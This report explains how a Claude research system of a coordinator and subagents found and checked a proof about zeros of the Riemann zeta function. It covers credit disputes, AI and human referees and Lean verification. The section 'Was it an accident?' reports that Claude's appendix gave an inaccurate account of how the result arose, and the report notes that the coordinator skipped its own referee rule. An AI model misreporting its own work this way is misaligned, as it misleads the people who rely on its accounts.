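The post credits 13 subagents with contributing ideas to E2 and E2-pairs, which is a generous count. Only three of them wrote reports that the coordinator told E2 to read. Another three started after E2 had finished, and they extended its result, for example by looking for the best window.

The other seven worked mostly on separate problems. One found three small improvements to a published table of bounds on zeros away from the critical line. Another produced a computer-assisted proof that Weil's form is positive for test functions so narrow that only the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 matter. Two of the seven helped indirectly by collecting number systems in which the Riemann hypothesis fails and building a tool that checked new ideas against them.

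The coordinator launched 60 subagents for the main search, of which 58 ran. The total excludes four that other subagents launched and seven that the coordinator started on a separate question after the paper was finished.

Claude's appendix to the first version of the paper gives a different number, 23 concurrent research agents. This probably refers to the search before E2. When E2 started, the session listed 30 other subagents. Three were referees, two were the cancelled runs, and two had started within the previous seven minutes, which leaves 23. Those 23 weren't all concurrent, since the coordinator had launched them in several waves over about 21 hours.

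### Three standing instructions

According to the same appendix, the coordinator gave its research agents three standing instructions:

- Write out an actual chain of reasoning.
- Test any proposed mechanism on cases where the equivalent of the Riemann hypothesis is false.
- Name the first step that isn't justified.

The first instruction ruled out vague suggestions, which nobody can refute. The test cases included the Davenport–Heilbronn and Epstein zeta functions and Beurling systems, in which a zeta function is built from another sequence of numbers in place of the primes. The coordinator chose Beurling systems built to have a zero off the critical line.

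The third instruction required any agent that couldn't prove something to report where its argument failed. The coordinator could then pass that information to later agents.

Briefs also usually included the coordinator's forecast of the result. Unlike the standard brief, E2's didn't mention any of these test cases. But it did include an instruction to put all substantive reasoning into files, which is why so much of the argument is on record.

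### A dead end that became useful

The coordinator opened 13 lines of attack in the first half hour. A few hours later it sent five more agents to measure how far existing methods could reach. Every line that ran ended in a proof that it couldn't work, a limit on what it could achieve, or a statement at least as hard to prove as the Riemann hypothesis. In most cases the first real step required the positivity of Weil's form, which is equivalent to the hypothesis.

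Sumner then asked what steps would bring a proof closer. The coordinator listed six, in order of difficulty, and started work on all of them at once. An agent called R4 took one of the hardest, which was to construct a mathematical object that would make Weil's form positive automatically. Within half an hour, R4 had shown that this was no easier than proving the hypothesis.

R4 also measured the obstacle by calculating the density that the explicit formula gives for the zeros, using only primes and known terms. At the heights it tested, this density was negative on 21% to 38% of the critical line. An operator R4 built from it had between 33 and 153 negative eigenvalues.

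The coordinator did nothing with this for twelve hours. In the evening, Sumner asked for more ideas, and the coordinator proposed seven new directions and launched four. One of them treated R4's negative eigenvalues as something to count.

### How E2 found that its task was impossible

E2 started at 21:29 UTC on 3 August. Its task was to find an upper bound for the negative index of Weil's form, which is the number of negative eigenvalues. The coordinator expected each off-line pair to account for exactly one negative eigenvalue, so a small bound derived from the primes would mean there were only a few off-line pairs.

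E2 read the earlier reports for seven minutes and logged nothing for the next 32. It then wrote a proof that the negative index, taken over all test functions, does equal the number of distinct off-line pairs. Bombieri had already published this observation in 2000, but E2 had no internet access and couldn't check.

The difficulty was that calculations require a finite family of test functions, which can miss off-line pairs. The family's negative index may then be smaller than the number of pairs, so an upper bound for the index doesn't limit the number of pairs. E2 found that detecting every pair would take at least about as many test functions as there are zeros. With that many, the only upper bound it could prove for the index was the number of test functions, which is useless.

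There was also nothing to measure, because all the zeros at computable heights are on the line and the negative index there is therefore zero. E2 wrote "There is nothing to fit" in its notes, then confirmed numerically that the index was zero in ten cases, using primes up to limits between 100 and 1,000,000 and two ranges of heights below 2,400. None of the cases had a negative eigenvalue, although the density was negative on between 21% and 42% of each range.

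R4's negative eigenvalues therefore had another explanation, which E2 argued was that R4's operator wasn't a finite piece of Weil's form. E2's own first test had also produced 33 negative eigenvalues, but these disappeared when it repeated the count without a step that magnified small numerical errors.

### Counting the positive eigenvalues instead

At 23:48 UTC, after logging almost nothing for about 37 minutes, E2 began a new section of its notes. This time it bounded the number of positive eigenvalues of the matrix G from below. Let p be that number, and let s be the number of distinct zeros on the critical line. As before, N is the number of zeros and K is the number of off-line pairs.

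The eigenvalues add up to N, so the positive ones add up to at least N. For a given number of positive eigenvalues, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, in which case it is at least N²/p. But the primes show that the squares of all the eigenvalues add up to only (4/3)N. Therefore N²/p is at most (4/3)N, which gives

p ≥ (3/4)N.

Each distinct zero on the line contributes at most one positive eigenvalue, and so does each off-line pair. This means that p ≤ s + K. However, an off-line pair contains two zeros, so s + 2K ≤ N. Doubling the first of these inequalities and subtracting the second gives

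s ≥ 2p − N ≥ (2 × 3/4 − 1)N = N/2.

If all the zeros were in off-line pairs, there could be at most N/2 positive eigenvalues. There are at least (3/4)N, so many of them must come from zeros on the line.

In the earlier example of eight simple and two double zeros, the eigenvalues add up to 12 and their squares to 16. So there are at least 12²/16 = 9 positive eigenvalues, and the argument guarantees 2 × 9 − 12 = 6 distinct zeros on the line, compared with the actual ten.

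E2 tested the formula for p using only primes. Near heights of 10,000, 50,000 and 1,000,000, the guaranteed number of positive eigenvalues was 0.766, 0.762 and 0.757 times the number of zeros, close to the predicted limit of 0.750. E2 also tried invented arrangements with none, a quarter or all of the zeros on the line, and the guaranteed number on the line never exceeded the true number. These tests checked the reasoning, but they couldn't provide new information about zeta's zeros at those heights, because those zeros were already known to be on the line.

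The run lasted three hours and 34 minutes. E2 asked for referees and listed its own doubts, starting with "Too strong to be new". The argument was short and relied on tools from the 1970s, so someone might already have found it, or it might contain a mistake E2 couldn't see. The coordinator told Sumner "my prior is that it's wrong" and sent the argument to three referees, which worked independently.

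### Was it an accident?

In the appendix to the first version of the paper, Claude called E2's discovery "The accident" and wrote that this line of research "was not aimed at proportions of zeros at all". The transcript contradicts the second statement. In the brief, the coordinator had asked, "can the negative-index route REPRODUCE a positive-proportion result?" and added that this would be worth a lot, even with a worse constant than existing ones.

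E2 reached a goal that was in its brief, but it did so by bounding the positive eigenvalues from below. Neither the brief nor the reports that E2 read contained anything about this approach.

The idea may also have come less suddenly than the notes suggest. At 22:31, 77 minutes before writing out the argument, E2 added a column to a table of results for the number of eigenvalues that must be positive, which is the first half of the calculation above. E2 may already have seen how to use this number, or may only have wanted a check on the negative eigenvalues. The transcript doesn't include E2's private reasoning, so it doesn't show which.

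### From one half to two thirds

After the first reviews found no fatal error, Sumner asked the coordinator to improve the result to two thirds. The coordinator saw two ways to do this. One was to improve the 3/4 by choosing a better window, and the other was to use more information about the off-line pairs. It gave each task to a new subagent.

The agent working on the window soon reached the limit of the first approach. The best window, Montgomery and Taylor's cosine window, raised 3/4 to only 0.7533, so the guaranteed proportion of zeros on the line became 2 × 0.7533 − 1, or 50.66%.

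The coordinator's brief for E2-pairs began with Montgomery's argument and the known result that, under the Riemann hypothesis, at least 5/6 of the zeros are distinct. Putting 5/6 in place of 3/4 in E2's formula would give exactly the target:

2 × 5/6 − 1 = 2/3.

But the 5/6 depends on multiplicities being whole numbers, because it uses the inequality m² ≥ 3m − 2, which is true for every whole number but false between 1 and 2. For example, at m = 1.5 the left side is 2.25 and the right side is 2.5. Eigenvalues can fall between 1 and 2 because nearby zeros overlap in the matrix.

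The coordinator had also considered the weaker inequality m² ≥ 2m − 1, which is true for all real numbers. Applying it to every positive eigenvalue at once gives p ≥ 2N − (4/3)N = (2/3)N. This is worse than the 3/4 that E2 already had, so the coordinator dismissed it and recommended studying higher powers of the eigenvalues instead. But another subagent found that the available calculations were too limited to help.

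E2-pairs read four files and then logged nothing for an hour and a half. It then spent about an hour on numerical experiments, whose results contradicted part of the brief. A little over three hours after starting, it wrote down the rank–trace inequality with a five-line proof.

Unlike the coordinator, E2-pairs applied the weaker inequality only to the zeros on the line and bounded the pairs off the line separately. It could then work with real eigenvalues and still obtain the constant that had seemed to need whole numbers.

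Four minutes after E2-pairs saved the inequality to a file, an infrastructure error stopped the agent in the middle of a sentence. It hadn't yet applied the inequality to the zeros. The coordinator found the file, checked the proof line by line, and restarted the same agent with a list of seven things to work out. Eleven minutes later, E2-pairs had a proof that the number of distinct zeros on the line is at least two thirds of the total.

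### The last step to simple zeros

This wasn't yet the published theorem, because it allowed the zeros on the line to be multiple. Suppose the line has N/3 simple zeros and N/3 double zeros. Each double zero counts twice, so these account for all N zeros. The line then has 2N/3 distinct zeros, as the bound requires, but only a third of the N zeros are simple. E2-pairs reported that its method gave only this one third for simple zeros.

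The earlier argument was better in this respect. A multiple zero on the line contributes one positive eigenvalue but counts as at least two zeros, just like an off-line pair. E2's calculation therefore still works if s counts only the simple zeros on the line and K also includes the multiple ones. The subagent that searched the literature noticed this, and the draft combined the half for simple zeros with the new two thirds for distinct points.

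After Claude's draft circulated, other Claude instances acting as referees noticed that the same regrouping works for the rank–trace inequality. This raised the bounds for simple zeros and for distinct zeros without changing the inequality or the calculation from the primes.

| Version | Distinct points on the line | Simple zeros on the line | All distinct zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft based on E2's argument | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
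| Draft after E2-pairs | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Paper dated 10 August | 2/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |

These are the bounds for a flat window, given as minimum shares of N. The paper's first title mentioned only that the zeros were on the line, but the title of Claude's revised version describes them as "simple and on the critical line".

### How autonomous was the search?

Anthropic describes E2 as an autonomous subagent, and the transcript supports this. E2 received no messages from people or other subagents during its run and never used the internet. The coordinator, not a person, wrote its brief. E2 chose its own experiments, abandoned the approach it had been given, and found another.

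The session as a whole was less autonomous. Sumner kept it going with short messages, and the coordinator launched both E2 and E2-pairs in response. He suggested the starting points for three of the early lines of attack, none of which led to the proof. He also set the target of two thirds, although the coordinator had guessed three minutes earlier that he would ask for it.

Within those limits, Claude made the mathematical decisions. According to Anthropic's history, the coordinator chose to study Weil's form and worked out that 5/6 would lead to two thirds. The two subagents supplied the arguments that worked.

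It is hard to say how often a search like this would succeed. In the appendix, Claude called its advice to readers who want to try something similar "a sample of one".

### Which version of Claude was it?

Anthropic has described the model only as "an unreleased research version of Claude". Its announcement, which it revised on 13 August, still used that description on 20 November. The published transcript of E2's run omits the model identifier and other technical data.

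Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model behind the theorem later became one of Anthropic's public releases, and they can't repeat the search with the same version. They also can't see how the model arrived at the two main ideas, because E2 and E2-pairs did much of their work during the long gaps in the logs.

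## What did people contribute, and who gets the credit?

Anthropic says Claude found every step of the proof. Jarred Sumner set the task and kept the search going. Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman then checked the argument, related it to earlier work and took responsibility for it. The paper first appeared under Claude's name and, eleven days later, under Alpöge and Furman's names. Anthropic also had to correct its account of the earlier mathematics because its announcement had left out Aryan.

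### What Sumner did

Sumner, who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. When the first session failed, he opened a second by asking Claude to resume the work and to "take a big leap of faith in your capabilities".

Claude declined at first. In the appendix to the first version of the paper, it quotes its reply to Sumner that the failure of the earlier ideas was "not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder". Claude added that a proof either survives refereeing or doesn't, and that "confidence is not an input to that". When Sumner answered "you need to believe in yourself", Claude agreed to work at full strength, provided it could report honestly whatever survived, even if nothing did.

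Sumner's messages prompted the coordinator to launch R4, E2 and E2-pairs, so Anthropic understates his part when it describes his input as mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". In Anthropic's history of the session, the messages that prompted these launches are as short as "Let's do all rungs now" and "Push it to 2/3".

Some of Sumner's interventions didn't help. The first two subagents never ran because he interrupted the session two minutes after their launch. He also suggested three starting points. Two involved the Lee–Yang theorem, a result from statistical physics that places all the zeros of certain functions on a circle, and both failed. The third involved the Deuring–Heilbronn phenomenon, in which a zero in an exceptional place repels other zeros, and it only reproduced known results. When the early attempts kept meeting the same obstacle, Sumner took this as a sign of progress,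 and the coordinator told him that identifying the obstacle didn't mean they had found a way past it.

His most useful contribution was to request new directions about 21 hours into the session, when nearly every result had been negative. Without that request, the coordinator might never have started E2. But the request contained no mathematics, and a program that sent similar messages at intervals might have had the same effect.

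### Did the encouragement help?

Anthropic wrote that the encouragement "seems to have helped" Claude overcome its initial scepticism. Claude wrote in the appendix that encouragement was useful because it "licensed breadth", but was no substitute for verification.

One successful run can't show whether Sumner's encouragement helped, because nobody knows what Claude would have done if he had made the same requests in neutral language. His messages also told Claude to continue, so "keep going" may have worked simply because it restarted the search. Many failures also followed encouragement, including all of the first approaches Claude tried after "you need to believe in yourself."

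E2 and E2-pairs never saw Sumner's messages, so any effect of the encouragement must have come through the coordinator, for example by making it more likely to launch new subagents. The encouragement doesn't seem to have made the coordinator less skeptical, because it first judged that E2's argument was probably wrong.

In a footnote to the original announcement, Anthropic says that a prompt with similar encouragement helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture was about functions built from polynomials that map points in space to other points. It said that such a function can always be reversed if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how it stretches or shrinks space near each point, is a nonzero constant. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 to find a counterexample in three dimensions.

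Two successes with encouraging prompts don't show whether encouragement helped, because we would also need to know how often such prompts failed and how often neutral ones succeeded. A proper test would repeat the same task many times, with encouraging messages in half the runs and equally frequent neutral messages in the other half. If encouragement doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, it would take about 200 runs of each kind to detect the difference reliably. At 31 million output tokens per run, the 400 runs would use about 12 billion tokens.

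Researchers have made such comparisons on much shorter tasks, with mixed results:

- *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) tested emotional wording on six kinds of task, including mathematical reasoning. The effect was weak and varied with the question, and stronger wording changed little.
- *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) includes results for Mistral 7B, a small model. Encouragement raised the motivation that the model reported before the task from 81.0 to 88.1, but its performance score was almost the same with encouragement (5.099) as without it (5.105).
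- *How Human is AI?* (2026) found that ChatGPT improved its answers more when people told it to take pride in them. Anger had a similar but smaller effect, so the benefit may not be specific to encouragement.

These results concern the quality of individual answers. They provide little evidence about whether encouragement can stop a model from giving up during a two-day search, which is how encouragement would most plausibly have helped here.

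### What the mathematicians did

After ten rounds of review by other instances, Claude judged that more checking of its own would add nothing and that the argument needed "a human analytic number theorist". Alpöge and Furman, at Anthropic, then read the proof in detail, checked it independently, worked out how it related to earlier results, and wrote a short informal note for experts.

The paper shrank from 35 pages in the version dated 10 August to 17 in the version dated 11 August. Anthropic's changelog attributes the revision to Claude, but the appendix to the 21 August version credits Furman and Alpöge with condensing the argument. Both could be true if Claude rewrote the paper along the lines of their note.

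Eric Easley directed the Lean work, established the 68.2% ceiling, and calculated the 81.1% average for Dirichlet L-functions with a colleague named Schrittwieser. The acknowledgments in the first version thank Easley only for the Lean proof, and the next version also thanks him for the ceiling. Claude found the proof of the main theorem, but the paper credits some of its other results to people.

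### Who is the author?

The paper on Anthropic's website and the one on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before journal publication, are versions of the same work. The arXiv version, dated 21 August, keeps most of the text of the 11 August revision. It adds an appendix on how Claude found the proof, adapted from the one in the first version, and a few further results. The listed author and the person responsible for mistakes changed at different times:

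| Date of version | Listed author | Responsible for remaining errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Claude | Claude |
| 11 August | Claude, Anthropic | Furman and Alpöge |
| 21 August | Alpöge and Furman | Alpöge and Furman |

In the first version, Furman and Alpöge took responsibility only for communicating the result, and Claude wrote that any remaining errors "are the author's". No person was therefore answerable for a mistake in the proof. The 11 August version fixed this while keeping Claude as the author.

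Alpöge and Furman say on the first page of the arXiv version that the argument was "discovered and written by Claude" and that they verified it. In 2023 arXiv told researchers not to list AI language tools as authors, which may explain why the byline changed.

The text still doesn't fully match the new byline. It contains the sentence "The author of this paper is a large language model developed by Anthropic", and the acknowledgments call Sumner "in every meaningful sense the paper's human co-author", although he isn't one of the two listed authors.

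Later papers divide the credit differently. In September, Lamzouri wrote that Claude had produced the proof and that Alpöge and Furman had verified it. In November, Zimeng Ye wrote in *Zeros of the Riemann zeta function on the critical line* (2026) that "Alpöge and Furman, using Claude" had raised the bound.

Lamzouri's description is more accurate. Ye's wording follows the byline, but it presents the two mathematicians as the discoverers and Claude as their tool. Sumner was using Claude when it found the argument, and the two mathematicians studied it afterward.

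Smithsonian Magazine reported that Alpöge had used Fable to find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and in that case he had prompted the model himself. If credit always went to the person who prompted the model, Sumner would get it for the theorem about the zeros. The arXiv byline instead names the people who checked the proof and can answer for it.

### Who gets credit for the earlier mathematics?

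Claude's proof also depends on earlier work. In its announcement of 10 August, Anthropic wrote that the result "draws heavily" on the work of Montgomery, Bombieri, and the team of Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh. The announcement didn't mention Aryan, who had calculated Montgomery's sum for the Fejér kernel without assuming the Riemann hypothesis before that team evaluated the whole function F.

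Anthropic added Aryan in two places on 13 August. He now comes before the team in the history of attempts to use Montgomery's techniques without assuming the hypothesis, and the description of Claude's finding now lists his results among those that Claude combined. The changelog mentions a revised paper with "additional historical context" but doesn't name Aryan.

The first version of the paper cited Aryan only as a "see also", after crediting the team with making the calculation fully explicit. In the acknowledgments, Claude credited "every analytic ingredient the argument uses" to the team and to the later papers by Goldston and Suriajaya. The error came from the subagent that searched the literature, which identified the team's paper as the source of the calculation. The 11 August version states that Aryan was first.

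Even the corrected history may be incomplete. Ye points out that M. Ram Murty and Alexandru Zaharescu had already treated Montgomery's pair correlation unconditionally in a paper they finalised in 2000. None of the three August versions lists that paper in its references. Zaharescu and three co-authors also set the five-twelfths record that Claude's result replaced.

Maynard told Howlett that the announcement was "remarkably restrained in avoiding overhyping" and that it gave due credit to earlier work. Howlett's article appeared on 12 August, one day before Anthropic added Aryan, so Maynard was praising the version that omitted Aryan.

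His judgement still seems broadly fair. Anthropic had stated near the start that Claude failed to prove the hypothesis and that Anthropic didn't expect these techniques to lead to a proof. It had also named the mathematicians whose recent work posed the problem that Claude solved. Leaving out Aryan was a real error about who came first, but Anthropic corrected it within three days.

Howlett contrasts Maynard's praise with the complaint that AI tends to copy mathematicians' results and present them as its own. He links to an earlier *Scientific American* article in which experts accused OpenAI of research misconduct over its mathematical results. Claude's handling of Aryan's paper was a milder fault, because Claude cited the paper from the start and never presented the calculation as its own.

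Concerns about credit had already led 16 mathematicians to publish the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union endorses. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the declaration asks researchers to disclose their use of AI, credit earlier work properly and publish in peer-reviewed outlets. It also warns against announcing results before other mathematicians can evaluate them through formal channels.

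Anthropic met the request for disclosure by publishing long accounts of what Claude and its subagents did. It met the request for proper credit only after the correction. It announced the theorem without waiting for formal review, although it had asked two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, to examine the paper at short notice. Goldston was on the team whose work the announcement credited, and he had written with Suriajaya about the problem Claude solved.

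## How was the proof checked?

Before Anthropic announced the theorem, eight of Claude's subagents tried to find a mistake in the argument, a computer checked a complete proof in Lean, and four mathematicians read the paper. The Lean proof is the strongest evidence that the theorem is true. But Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, or whether somebody had already proved the result, so the other checks still mattered.

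### The AI referees

The coordinator launched three referees within ten minutes of receiving E2's claim that half of the zeros are on the critical line. It gave each referee one suspected weakness and a plan for attacking it, and the referees could not read each other's reports. Anthropic's history of the session records what they tried.

Zeros outside the range from T to 2T also contribute to the matrix, so Referee A checked whether they could add positive eigenvalues that the argument would wrongly credit to zeros inside the range. The referee tried to build a counterexample by crowding hundreds of invented off-line zeros around the ends of the range and putting none on the line. A valid lower bound for the number of zeros on the line must then be zero or less, and the argument's bound was negative in every test.

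Referee B looked for a hidden use of the Riemann hypothesis in the calculation from the primes, which would have made the theorem conditional. The referee reduced the calculation to a mean-value theorem of Montgomery and Vaughan that assumes nothing about the zeros. The reduction also showed that the argument needed no information about pairs of nearby primes.

Referee C checked the linear algebra, including the claim that an off-line pair adds one positive eigenvalue but counts as two zeros. It wrote its own program for the explicit formula instead of reusing E2's. It also ran the tests on Davenport–Heilbronn and Epstein functions and noticed that E2's argument shows at least three quarters of the zeros are distinct.

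All three accepted the part they had examined, but A and B both found a gap in E2's write-up. E2 had relied on a false premise about the mass matrix, which records how much the test functions overlap. This matrix is so close to singular that dividing by it can greatly magnify tiny errors. In one of Claude's tests, the matrix's smallest eigenvalue was about 2 × 10^(−12) after scaling. The same problem had produced the 33 spurious negative eigenvalues in E2's first experiment.

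Referee A suggested leaving out the mass matrix. Dividing by it was unnecessary because the number of positive eigenvalues is the same in any coordinates. The coordinator then gave a fourth referee, D, a list of five technical gaps and two possible repairs. D rejected both repairs and proved that A's suggestion worked. D also replaced approximations at the ends of the range and in the contribution of distant zeros with explicit error bounds, which didn't change the final constant. The first version of the paper credits D with the whole repair, although the logs show that A proposed it.

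Another subagent received only the statement of the prime-side formula, without E2's work, and found two proofs of it. Such a check can expose mistakes that a reader might miss by following the original reasoning too closely. A further referee saw only the draft paper and recommended accepting it after minor changes, provided an editor also consulted another expert.

Two more referees examined the rank–trace inequality when E2-pairs produced it. Referee Y proved it from the statement alone in under two minutes, and the published proof follows Y's arrangement. Referee X checked the direction of every inequality and pointed out that the result depends on how the matrices are scaled, so the paper had to specify the scale.

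Y gave the two-thirds result a 93% chance of being correct, assuming that the calculation from the primes was right. X gave the inequality itself at least a 99% chance but the whole theorem only about 40%, because it hadn't examined that calculation.

These referees worked separately, but they were all instances of Claude and could share the same misconceptions. The coordinator also broke its own rule by moving on to the next stage before the last of the first three referees had reported. The eight referees reviewed the one-half result and the two-thirds result for distinct zeros on the line, but none of them saw the final theorem, which is a stronger statement about simple zeros. Other instances found it after the draft had circulated, and several more checked it before Claude adopted it.

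### The search for an earlier proof

Anthropic says that Claude's subagents downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already made the discovery. In the 21 August version of their paper, Alpöge and Furman give 54 as the total for both sessions, and some of those papers served other purposes. A subagent studying Weil's form, for example, downloaded work by Alain Connes and Caterina Consani to explain a pattern in its own results.

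The subagent responsible for the literature looked for the same theorem and also read the papers on pair correlation in full to find out why earlier mathematicians had obtained less from the same calculation. They had tried to discard terms from the sum, which required all the zeros to be very close to the line. This made it more plausible that experts had missed a short argument.

A search like this can find an earlier proof, but it can't rule one out. This one also missed that Aryan's calculation came first.

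### Tests with known zeros

The entries of the matrix G can be calculated from the primes or from the zeros, and the two answers should agree. Claude made this comparison with three separately written programs, using between 2,000 and 3,700 known zeros. The largest difference between corresponding entries ranged from 1.1 parts in 100 million to 1 part in a million of the largest entry.

The match was closest for heights between 600 and 1,200, where the matrix has 436 rows. The calculation from the primes used only prime powers up to 95. A wrong sign or a missing factor of 2π in the explicit formula would almost certainly have produced a much larger difference. In the first version of the paper, Claude attributed the remaining difference to leaving out higher zeros.

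Claude also replaced known zeros with invented ones to see whether E2's bound ever exceeded the true number. In the first three rows of this table, an off-line pair replaces every zero between heights of 600 and 1,200:

| Invented arrangement | Guaranteed number on the line | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs 0.0001 from the line | −319 | 0 |
| All pairs 0.2 from the line | −358 | 0 |
| All pairs 0.45 from the line | −553 | 0 |
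| Half the zeros on the line, pairs at another quarter of the heights | 22 | 255 |

The rank–trace inequality is a statement about all matrices, so Claude could test it without using any zeros of the zeta function. It tried 100,000 random cases and 300 that an optimisation program had adjusted to try to make the inequality fail. The inequality held in all of them. The smallest gap between the two sides was zero, in cases where they should be equal.

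In one such case, which is easy to check by hand, P has eigenvalues 1 and 0, and Q has eigenvalues 0 and 2 in the same two directions. The rank of P is 1, and the other side of the inequality is 2 + 8 − 4 − 5 = 1. If Claude had written 3b instead of 4b, the other side would have been 2, and this case would have exposed the mistake.

### Why the tests don't prove the theorem

The theorem describes the limit as T tends to infinity, which no computation can reach. The errors that become negligible in that limit are still large at low heights. Claude applied the rank–trace inequality to the zeros between heights 1,000 and 2,000. All of these zeros are on the line, but the inequality guaranteed this for only 49% of them. Zeros near the ends of the range accounted for 12 percentage points of the shortfall from two thirds. The rest arose because the squared norm was 1.387 times the trace rather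 than 4/3 times.

No figure at these heights would prove the theorem or count against it. The paper calls these tests "illustrative only" and doesn't use them in any proof.

Patterns in the primes can also hold over a vast range and then fail. The logarithmic integral of x is larger than the number of primes up to x for every x where anyone has computed both, but Littlewood proved in 1914 that the order reverses infinitely often.

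Claude used SymPy, a computer algebra program, for another 31 checks, all of which succeeded. They covered the constants in the main terms, such as the L³/6 in the sum over primes, and the way the pieces combine to give two thirds. These checks could have caught an arithmetic mistake, but they didn't test whether the error terms become negligible. For that, the paper relies on written proofs, which Lean later checked.

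### The Lean proof

A small program called the kernel checks each step of a Lean proof. Claude worked with Easley on the formal version, which builds on Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll added the theory of the zeta function to that library, including a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, as they describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025).

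The new definitions are short:

- A nontrivial zero is a complex number where Mathlib's zeta function equals 0 and whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1.
- Its multiplicity is the order to which the function vanishes there.
- N(T, 2T) is the sum of the multiplicities of the zeros with heights above T and at most 2T.
- S(T, 2T) is the number of those zeros that have real part exactly 1/2 and multiplicity exactly 1.

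The main theorem then states that for every ε > 0 there is a height T₀ such that, for every T ≥ T₀,

(2/3 − ε) × N(T, 2T) ≤ S(T, 2T).

This theorem states the paper's 2/3 − o(1) bound in full. Other theorems in the files replace 2/3 with the exact form of 0.6725, or give the corresponding bounds for distinct zeros. The files also cover individual Dirichlet L-functions and the derivative of ξ. They don't include the 81.1% average over many L-functions, which depends on separate derivations outside Lean.

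A Lean theorem can begin with assumptions. If one of them were the Riemann hypothesis, Lean would accept a proof that two thirds of the zeros are on the line. The main theorems here have no such assumptions. The files also include proofs of the standard results that the paper cites, including Weil's explicit formula and the Montgomery–Vaughan inequality. Claude and Easley adapted several of these proofs from PrimeNumberTheoremAnd, a public Lean project. They also proved von Neumann's trace inequality and Sylvester's law for Hermitian forms because Mathlib didn't yet contain them.

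Lean can list every axiom that a proof depends on. For these theorems, Anthropic reports only the three standard ones:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` allows a proof to treat equivalent objects as equal.
- `Classical.choice` is a form of the axiom of choice.

Much of Mathlib uses the same three axioms. If part of the proof were missing, the list would also include an axiom for `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts in place of a proof, with a warning.

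The formal proof doesn't follow the paper line by line. For distinct zeros, it uses a variant of the rank–trace inequality with different weights, which shows that twice their number is at least 6N − 3N − (4/3)N = (5/3)N. The Lean check therefore confirms the theorem, but not every statement in the paper. For example, all three August versions contain the mistaken claim that the proof's inputs hold for Davenport–Heilbronn functions.

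### What Comparator adds

Someone could write Lean files that appear to prove something they don't. For example, they could redefine a symbol such as "not" so that a theorem looks right but means something else. The Comparator tool guards against this. The organisation behind Lean developed it for competitions in which AI systems submit proofs.

It uses two files. The challenge file states the theorem with a placeholder for the proof, and the solution file states it again with a real one. As the documentation for Lean's *Comparator* explains, the tool compiles each file in a sandbox, a restricted environment that stops one from tampering with the other. It then makes three checks:

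1. Every definition used in the theorem's statement is the same in both files.
2. The proof uses only the permitted axioms.
3. The kernel accepts the solution when Comparator runs it through again.

Users can also add a second, separately written kernel, so that a bug in one is less likely to let a false proof through.

Anthropic reports that Claude's proof passes Comparator's check. But Comparator's guarantee depends on a trustworthy challenge file, and here both files come from Anthropic. Passing shows that Claude proved the statement in the challenge file. Someone still has to read that statement and decide whether it correctly expresses the theorem about the zeta function.

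### What a person still has to check

The definitions and main statements fill about a page, so checking them is much less work than checking the proof. The reader has to confirm that the zeros are counted with multiplicity on one side of the inequality, that the right conditions apply on the other, and that ε and T₀ appear in the right order. If the theorem let ε depend on T₀, it could be trivially true, because any ε above 2/3 makes the left side negative or zero.

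Other problems are harder to see. Lean's functions must always return a value, so its function for counting the members of a set returns 0 if the set is infinite. The sum in the definition of N also returns 0 if it has infinitely many nonzero terms. If there were infinitely many zeros between T and 2T, the theorem would reduce to 0 ≤ 0, which is trivially true. There are only finitely many, so the definitions work as intended, but a reader has to know this or look for a proof.

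The reader also has to be sure that Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly. Mathlib contains proofs that its function equals the series 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … wherever the series converges, and that the function is complex-differentiable everywhere except at s = 1, and only the zeta function has both properties.

### The human readers

Alpöge and Furman could judge both the formal statement and the argument in the paper. The 11 August version credits them with "an independent re-derivation of the argument", which is a stronger check than reading the proof.

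Conrey and Goldston were the first named readers from outside Anthropic. Conrey had once held the record for the proportion, and Goldston had worked on the problem that Claude solved, so both were well placed to recognise an earlier proof or a misuse of the pair correlation results. The paper thanks them for "carefully reading the manuscript and for their comments", but that doesn't mean they verified every step, and Anthropic says they read it at short notice.

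The revised paper that Anthropic posted on 13 August is easier to check. Claude's 11 August text reduces five main theorems to two and puts the core of the proof in a single line:

simple zeros on the line ≥ rank P ≥ 4 tr G − 2N − ‖G‖² = (2 − R)N,

apart from negligible errors. Here P contains only the simple zeros on the line, and R is the window's constant, 4/3 for a flat window. A reader can take the three steps one at a time. The revision also omits the numerical tests and the SymPy checks, which appear only in the first version.

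None of the August versions names a journal, and nobody outside Anthropic seems to have publicly reported rebuilding the Lean files. Anyone could rebuild them, because the files are public and the paper lists the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib. A successful rebuild would confirm that the proof compiles and passes Comparator on a computer that Anthropic doesn't control. Lamzouri's separate proof in September supports the theorem without depending on those files.

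## What have mathematicians built on the result?

By November 2026, mathematicians had found two more proofs of Claude's theorem, raised its main constant from 67.25% to 67.35%, and adapted the method to shorter ranges of heights. Most of this work started from a proof by Youness Lamzouri, dated 9 September, which replaces Claude's large matrix with a single inequality. In November, Zimeng Ye showed that methods from 2000 were enough to prove the theorem.

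### Lamzouri's proof

Lamzouri describes Claude's argument as "technically intricate" and its main mechanism as "not immediately transparent". His own proof uses a Hilbert space, a space that can have infinitely many dimensions and whose vectors have lengths and angles between them. The vectors in his proof are functions on the interval from −1/2 to 1/2. Their inner product, which plays the role of the dot product, is the integral of one function times the complex conjugate of the other.

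He first rescales the zeros up to height T so that the average gap is about 1. A zero on the critical line becomes a real number, and an off-line pair becomes a complex number z and its conjugate z̄. Let η be the square root of the window, scaled so that the window has area 1. The vector for the zero at z is

f_z(u) = η(u) · e^(−2πiuz).

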